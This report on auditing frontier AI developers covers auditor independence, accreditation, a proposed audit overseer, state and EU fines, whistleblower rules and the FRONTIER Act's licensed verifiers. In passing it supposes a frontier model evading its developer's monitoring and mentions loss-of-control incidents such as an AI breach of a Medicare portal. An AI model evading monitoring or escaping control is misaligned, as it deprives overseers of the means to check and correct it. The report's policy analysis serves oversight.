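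Other professions typically treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier auditors could stay below such a limit. For example, a specialist that audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees would get 16.7% of its income from each, and it would need at least seven equal clients to get under 15%. A large firm with other business could comply easily, so a strict limit might shift work to large firms from the specialists who understand it best.

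Refusing payment avoids this problem, but METR also uses the free access it gets from AI companies for its own research and engineering, and such access can be worth as much to a research group as a fee. Worry about future invitations can influence a report too, as METR acknowledged in the Hugging Face case. Groups that refuse payment also need donors to cover their costs, which limits how many audits they can do.

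Pooled funding addresses the fee most directly. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $500,000 from a company at the Illinois threshold and $10 million from one with $10 billion in revenue. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers or large business customers could pay. Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so they have good reason to want accurate audits, but this gives them no reason to care about harms their policies exclude. Brundage and colleagues endorse no single model because the evidence is thin, but they call for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

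Rotating auditors wastes a lot of time when the subject is complicated. METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic, and a new auditor each year would spend much of its time learning how the company works. If only two or three auditors are qualified, they may just swap clients.

Cooling-off periods should also cover people who move from an overseer to a firm it inspects. KPMG, a large accounting firm, hired staff from the American audit overseer and obtained confidential lists of the audits the overseer planned to inspect. KPMG partners then revised the paperwork for some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

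A long ban on moving between AI companies and auditors could exclude many of the few people with the right skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a recent employee of an AI company do a narrow technical task on an audit but not lead it. They suggest a similar compromise on shares, which many AI experts own. Lead auditors should hold none directly in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs.

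Illinois could get much of the benefit of the Gujarat system if a state office chose the auditor from a shortlist and the developer paid a set fee into a state account. That would require an amendment, since the act lets the developer hire the auditor.

### Accreditation and notified bodies

An independent auditor can still be incompetent, and accreditation is the usual check on competence. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany. Britain has UKAS, while the United States has several, including ANAB. These bodies review a certifier's procedures, check its staff's qualifications, watch its auditors at work and return regularly. They can suspend or withdraw accreditation.

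ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, treats the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality and restricts certifiers from auditing systems on which they have recently advised. ISO/IEC 42006 adds further requirements, including what the certifier's auditors need to know about AI. Accreditation shows that a certifier can judge a vendor's management system, but not that it can tell whether a frontier model would evade its developer's monitoring.

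The Illinois act requires that second kind of knowledge. Auditors must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models, which accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 would not establish. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the act. In financial auditing, a phrase like this refers to an extensive set of written rules. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria existed. A group of evaluators that includes METR and Transluce has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers areas including independence, access and disclosure of conflicts. It is debatable whether this standard counts as "generally accepted".

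Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme for frontier auditors. A basic level would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in fields such as biosecurity or the control of AI agents. People without the credential could still do technical work under an accredited lead auditor.

A notified body's designation is often based on accreditation. Under the AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It can't offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement, and it must have enough staff who understand AI, data and the relevant standards. The provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, as PIP did.

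The designation covers particular laws and products, so a body qualified to assess machinery may not be authorized to assess face recognition. The European Commission's NANDO database lists the bodies designated under each EU law. A biometrics company that may need a notified body by December 2027 should check there how many are currently designated under the AI Act, and ask early how long the wait is. When the EU tightened its medical device rules after the PIP scandal, too few notified bodies were ready, and partly for that reason it extended the deadlines for older devices in 2023.

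### An overseer for the auditors

Accreditation mostly examines whether an auditor can do good work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron collapsed, also examines whether particular audits were good. It is a private nonprofit that registers the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets their standards, inspects a selection of their audits, and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. Listed companies pay most of the board's costs through a levy.

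Inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors pick many audits that look risky. Even so, two decades of oversight have not made financial audits reliably good. But without the inspections, investors would have little idea how often auditors fall short.

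Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious failures. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than the government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Government approval of its standards would give it authority. To check an audit, an inspector could have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Because there are only a few frontier audits a year, the body could repeat part of every one. Proposals to license private verification organisations would need a comparable overseer with the power to withdraw licences.

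Such a body could come under the influence of the people it oversees or of one government. The proposal would therefore give many board seats to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, fund the body from several sources and let more than one government appoint members. Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from a bigger market for assessments, although the body would also oversee those organisations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This is most likely if auditors and developers write the standards between themselves.

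The idea also appeals to some opponents of a new federal agency. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the proposed federal FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but warns that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. An overseer would therefore have to require auditors to keep their working papers for inspectors to examine.

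### The accord's undefined auditor

The six companies that signed the White House accord must each hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, but neither the accord nor the December timetable specifies who qualifies. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted the day after the signing that the accord named no auditors.

Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord also doesn't explain what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that reviews controls it helped to design, much as Andersen advised the company it audited. Because the accord leaves this open, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) complains more broadly that the companies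 remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules. It argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Roughly this kind of undercutting had happened in Gujarat, where the going price of an audit was too low to pay for the measurements.

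Schellman and A-LIGN both sell accredited audits, so they would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation. Such a rule could also shut out research nonprofits that have more experience with frontier models. The objection is still correct. The White House could answer much of it without choosing between the two groups, by requiring each company to publish its auditor's name, qualifications, fees and other ties to the company, as well as the scope of the work. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force behind the timetable. Clayton has relevant experience because he previously headed the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB.

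### How many qualified auditors there are

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but a developer can't simply hire a government institute as its auditor.

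If a thorough audit of one developer takes ten people six months, auditing all six accord companies at once would take 60 people, about as many as METR and Apollo had combined. Those people would have to stop most of their research and testing, including the work that keeps audit methods up to date. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably cover all frontier developers at the lower assurance levels, but not at the highest.

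Accounting and security firms could supply many more auditors. Matching model versions to dated reviews is ordinary audit work, and an experienced accountant may do it better than an AI researcher. But judging whether reviewers asked the right questions about a model requires AI expertise. Desai makes the same distinction. Mixed teams are the obvious answer, as long as one lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole report. Brundage and colleagues would also train academics, including graduate students, who often have the technical skills and would benefit from the income.

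Fear of lawsuits may keep some qualified people out of auditing. A small auditor whose report caused a developer's share price to fall could face a claim far larger than its fee, so it might decline the riskiest clients. The safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues propose could also protect auditors from such claims, as long as someone remains liable if the audited system causes harm.

A sudden legal requirement could lower audit quality by creating more demand than competent auditors can meet. Illinois has left time to train auditors before its first audits in 2028. The accord's signatories had four weeks' notice of their deadline.

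## What follows when a check finds a fault

A check protects people only if someone acts on what it finds. In the Illinois example, the developer had promised not to use any unreleased model inside the company before a risk review, but the auditor found that it had used its most capable model there for 19 days without one. That finding can reach the developer's managers, its board, the state, the public, a court, an insurer or a customer. The developer can influence almost all of these routes, and the fine it risks is small for a company of its size.

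### Where the finding goes

The managers usually hear of the fault first. They can repair the launch software so that it blocks unapproved models, or weaken the promise. The promise was stricter than the Illinois act requires, so the developer could rewrite its framework to promise only the legal minimum. It would have to publish and justify the change, but the next auditor could report full compliance even if nothing inside the company had changed. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the act doesn't oblige the developer to adopt them.

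The board can overrule the managers, delay the next model or replace the executive responsible. However, the act doesn't require anyone to show directors the audit report, so managers may give them a reassuring summary instead. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards receive the full, unredacted report. Under the White House accord, outside assessors' reports at least go to a board committee, though the committee's members may want the next launch as much as the managers do.

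State officials receive only the redacted copy, and according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), no provision gives any state body an explicit right to the full text. The attorney general could try to obtain the full report by suing, but would need grounds, and the redactions may hide them. The developer's own description of what it removed may be the best clue to those grounds.

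The public gets the same redacted copy, plus the developer's summary. In the example, the developer could truthfully open that summary with the 196 model versions that followed the rule and put the 19 days on a later page.

Private individuals can't sue under the Illinois act. Someone injured by a model could still sue under other law and use the audit as evidence that the company's controls were weak. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. Privilege doesn't cover a report that the developer must publish, but it might protect a private review commissioned by the developer's lawyers before the auditor arrives. A confidential settlement can also keep evidence from the public. At trial, the injured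 person would have to prove that the unreviewed use caused the injury.

### Fines in three states and the EU

| | Maximum fine | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general, in court |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general, in court |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general, in court |
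| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

Under the Illinois act, a court can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a banned false statement or doesn't report a critical safety incident. The court sets the fine according to the severity of the violation. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must also report critical safety incidents, but the act sets no fine if it fails to do so, because the clause on fines mentions only large developers.

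The European Commission's AI Office can investigate a developer, and the Commission can order the developer to comply with the law or reduce a systemic risk. If necessary, it can also restrict a model or have the developer withdraw or recall it. These powers may worry a developer more than a fine, because they can stop its sales. The developer can offer binding commitments to avoid an order. It can also challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

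Enforcement has barely begun. The New York and Illinois acts are not yet in force, and no fine under California's act or the EU's rules for general-purpose models appears to be public. EU investigations of technology companies can be slow. The Commission took two years to fine the social network X under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

### Whether a fine is worth avoiding

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, or about 17.5 hours' worth. If the company thinks there is only a 10% chance that the state will discover the violation and win a case, the expected cost falls to $100,000, or 0.02% of revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for that company would be $1.5 billion.

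A fine deters a company that cares only about profit only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the company's gain from the violation. If a developer can earn an extra $5 million by skipping a review and launching early, and the chance of a penalty is 10%, the fine would have to exceed $50 million. The Illinois maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

A developer may save money by breaking the rules even if officials are certain to notice. If an audit takes ten people six months at $300,000 per person per year, it costs $1.5 million. A developer that skipped its first audit would risk a penalty of at most $1 million. In the second year, the maximum penalty rises to $3 million, which is more than the audit would cost.

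Few large companies would make this calculation so crudely, because a lawsuit by an attorney general also takes up executives' time, alarms customers and gives the state access to internal documents. But these consequences also depend on someone noticing the fault, so a state could increase deterrence somewhat by looking harder for faults. Illinois charges large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its act, which could help pay for the staff to do this. In New York City, the agency that enforces the bias audit law has mostly waited for complaints.

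### False statements

The Illinois act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. California's act has a similar ban.

An audit strengthens this rule because it changes what the developer knows. Before the audit, managers might honestly and reasonably have believed that every model had passed its review. If they repeated the claim after reading about the 19 days, they would struggle to plead good faith. The rule also covers statements that are not in the framework, such as those in a blog post or sales presentation.

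A developer can avoid the problem by making claims too vague to be false, such as "We take internal deployment seriously." Customers should therefore ask for claims that someone could disprove, such as how many models ran without a review last year. The Illinois act also sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, so any penalty would have to come from other laws, such as those on fraud.

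### Employees who report a fault

Employees may know about a violation that the auditor missed or the developer redacted. In Illinois, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to state or federal authorities. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, so the act protects an honest and reasonable mistake. It also protects some reports made inside the company. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and pass the disclosures to officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any director the employee accuses.

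This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed the 19 days would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. The special protection also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. Even if it had applied to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, it would not have protected a conversation with METR as such.

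The act also doesn't list retaliation among the violations that can lead to a fine, and it gives employees no new right to sue. A covered employee who lost their job might therefore also need the general Whistleblower Act to win compensation. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, according to DLA Piper.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bipartisan congressional draft released in June 2026, offers a stronger remedy. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that workers retaliated against for reporting a violation of federal AI law could get their jobs back, along with double back pay, damages and legal costs. The draft covers independent contractors as well as employees, which matters because the industry hires many outside testers.

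### Licensing private verifiers

Some reformers want to replace the ordinary auditor with a private company that holds a government licence. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in 2019 under the name "regulatory markets". Under their plan, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. AI companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licences of those that fail to achieve the outcomes.

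The versions since then differ most in what a company gets for passing.

| Proposal | Licensed body's task | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Oversee companies to achieve outcomes the government has set | Not an essential part of the plan |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Certify models or applications | A defence for certified developers in some lawsuits over injury or property damage |
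| Virginia SB 384, enacted in 2026 | None; the state is studying the idea | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Audit compliance and judge whether safeguards are adequate | Immunity for the verifier |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill | Judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate | Immunity for the verifier |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that earlier versions of Virginia's bill would have created a licensing system. Legislators then reduced the bill to a study by the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science.

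The federal proposals call the licensed bodies "independent verification organizations". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues in July. As of its last update in September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill since its referral to House committees on 23 July. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the June draft unlikely to pass because some companies and members of Congress opposed it.

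### How the FRONTIER Act would handle the same finding

Licensed verification would apply only to "very large" developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines these as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. Smaller developers above a lower threshold would undergo an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois.

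If a licensed verifier discovered the 19 days, the timetable in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would work as follows:

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will correct the fault.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether the correction is adequate.
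4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings that includes this opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

This would close several of the gaps in Illinois. The developer could not delay the government's copy, and officials could see the full report and its supporting material on request. If an attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have to review it within 30 days. If the verifier concluded that an earlier reassuring finding no longer held, it would have to issue a new report within seven days.

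Federal fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, so breaking the framework for 19 days could cost $19 million. In Illinois, the same breach might count as a single first violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. Zweifel-Keegan considers the June draft's similar daily fines a vast increase over the state limits. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the daily fines may be less strict, because a state could penalise several violations on a single day. For a breach that lasts weeks, the federal fines would probably be higher.

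The bill's strongest power concerns imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model, even if only employees used it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day. The Secretary could also decline to act, and the bill would allow no other federal official to restrict a model on these grounds.

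The bill also defines a reportable incident more broadly. A loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so one could at least argue that OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal qualifies. In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors are targeting laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the bill but the new office enforced it weakly, the states could no longer fill the gap.

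### Arguments over licensed verifiers

Supporters argue that private verifiers can hire specialists and change their methods faster than an agency can. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* responds to the alternative of having government scientists run the tests by arguing that the tests that could show when a system is safe don't exist yet and must be developed quickly. Competing organisations may well find better methods than a single office. But the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for the government's own testing centre and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale, so the draft's sponsors evidently think that government can build expertise too.

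Fathom, the nonprofit that developed and promotes the verification model, welcomed the FRONTIER Act and wants to keep refining it. Fathom takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

The main objection is that verifiers will compete to be lenient, since developers would still choose their own verifiers. Supporters can reply that a lax verifier would lose its licence. Under the bill, the Under Secretary could order a second assessment to reproduce a finding, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. The Gujarat experiment suggests that second checks help a great deal, but its auditors were also assigned at random and paid centrally, and the bill includes neither measure.

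Judging verifiers by results, as Hadfield and Clark suggest, is especially hard for catastrophes. Suppose a careless verifier oversees five developers for five years, and each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that none occurs is 78% (0.99²⁵). For a careful verifier whose clients each have a 0.1% chance, it is 98%. If neither verifier's clients had a catastrophe in those five years, the government could not tell the two verifiers apart by their records. It would have to inspect their work, which requires the expertise that licensing was supposed to make less necessary.

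The bill's standard is also loose, because a developer passes if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who expected the model to cure several diseases could accept a very large risk. The Under Secretary would need to write rules on how to estimate the benefits and the risk.

Under SB 813 as introduced, a certificate would have helped the developer defend itself in court, so a careless certifier could have weakened the case of someone the model later injured. The argument for such a defence is that companies need a reason to volunteer for scrutiny. That argument is weaker when verification is compulsory, and the summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such defence for developers.

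Its immunity for verifiers is nevertheless very broad. If a verifier had assessed a catastrophic risk and the catastrophe then happened, people could sue the verifier only over a death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A business that lost $500 million in a cyberattack could not sue it at all. Small verifiers need some protection from huge claims, but a cap on damages would provide it and still make them pay something for negligence, as French courts ordered TÜV Rheinland to do after the breast implant scandal.

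Critics also fear that the cost will favour large companies. Verification costing $2 million a year would take 4% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $50 million, but 0.02% at one with $10 billion. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds largely address this objection. The objection is more serious for a voluntary scheme that offers legal protection, because only companies that can afford a certificate would get the protection.

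A licence may also bring a developer more favourable publicity than the audit justifies. The developer could advertise that a "federally licensed verifier" had assessed it without mentioning what the verifier had been unable to see. The bill requires each report to describe any material limit on scope or access, but this does not help people who see only the advertisement.

### Insurers and public buyers

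An insurer can respond to a bad audit by raising the premium, requiring a fix or refusing cover. A few companies already link insurance to technical checks. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents alongside its own standard, and the German reinsurer Munich Re has for years examined how well AI tools work and then offered cover in case they perform below an agreed level. A company that hides a bad audit when it applies for insurance risks losing its cover, because insurers can often cancel a policy that rests on a material misstatement.

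Most of the market for AI insurance is less developed. Some American insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies. An insurer that excludes these losses has no reason to read an AI audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle such requests quickly and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover for AI risks.

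Insurance also does little about the largest harms. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a $5 billion one, so it has no financial reason to limit damage beyond the first $50 million.

Governments have more influence as buyers than their fines suggest, because losing a government contract can cost a company far more than a $1 million fine. US federal agencies normally buy cloud services only after a security review, which usually involves an outside assessor. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office required agencies to test high-impact AI systems before use, assess their effects and monitor them afterwards. Someone not involved in developing the system had to review the assessment, but that reviewer could work for the same agency, and the agency's chief AI officer could waive the requirements. Brundage and colleagues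 would go further by including frontier AI audits in procurement rules, with the strictest requirements for areas such as health and defence.

Without waiting for such rules, a hospital buying a triage tool can use its contract to require the vendor to pass on any adverse audit finding within a set number of days, correct the fault by a deadline and show the results of a retest. If the vendor doesn't comply, the hospital can suspend payment or switch the tool off. That threat is less convincing if the hospital can't run its emergency department without the tool, so the hospital should keep a working manual procedure and practise using it.
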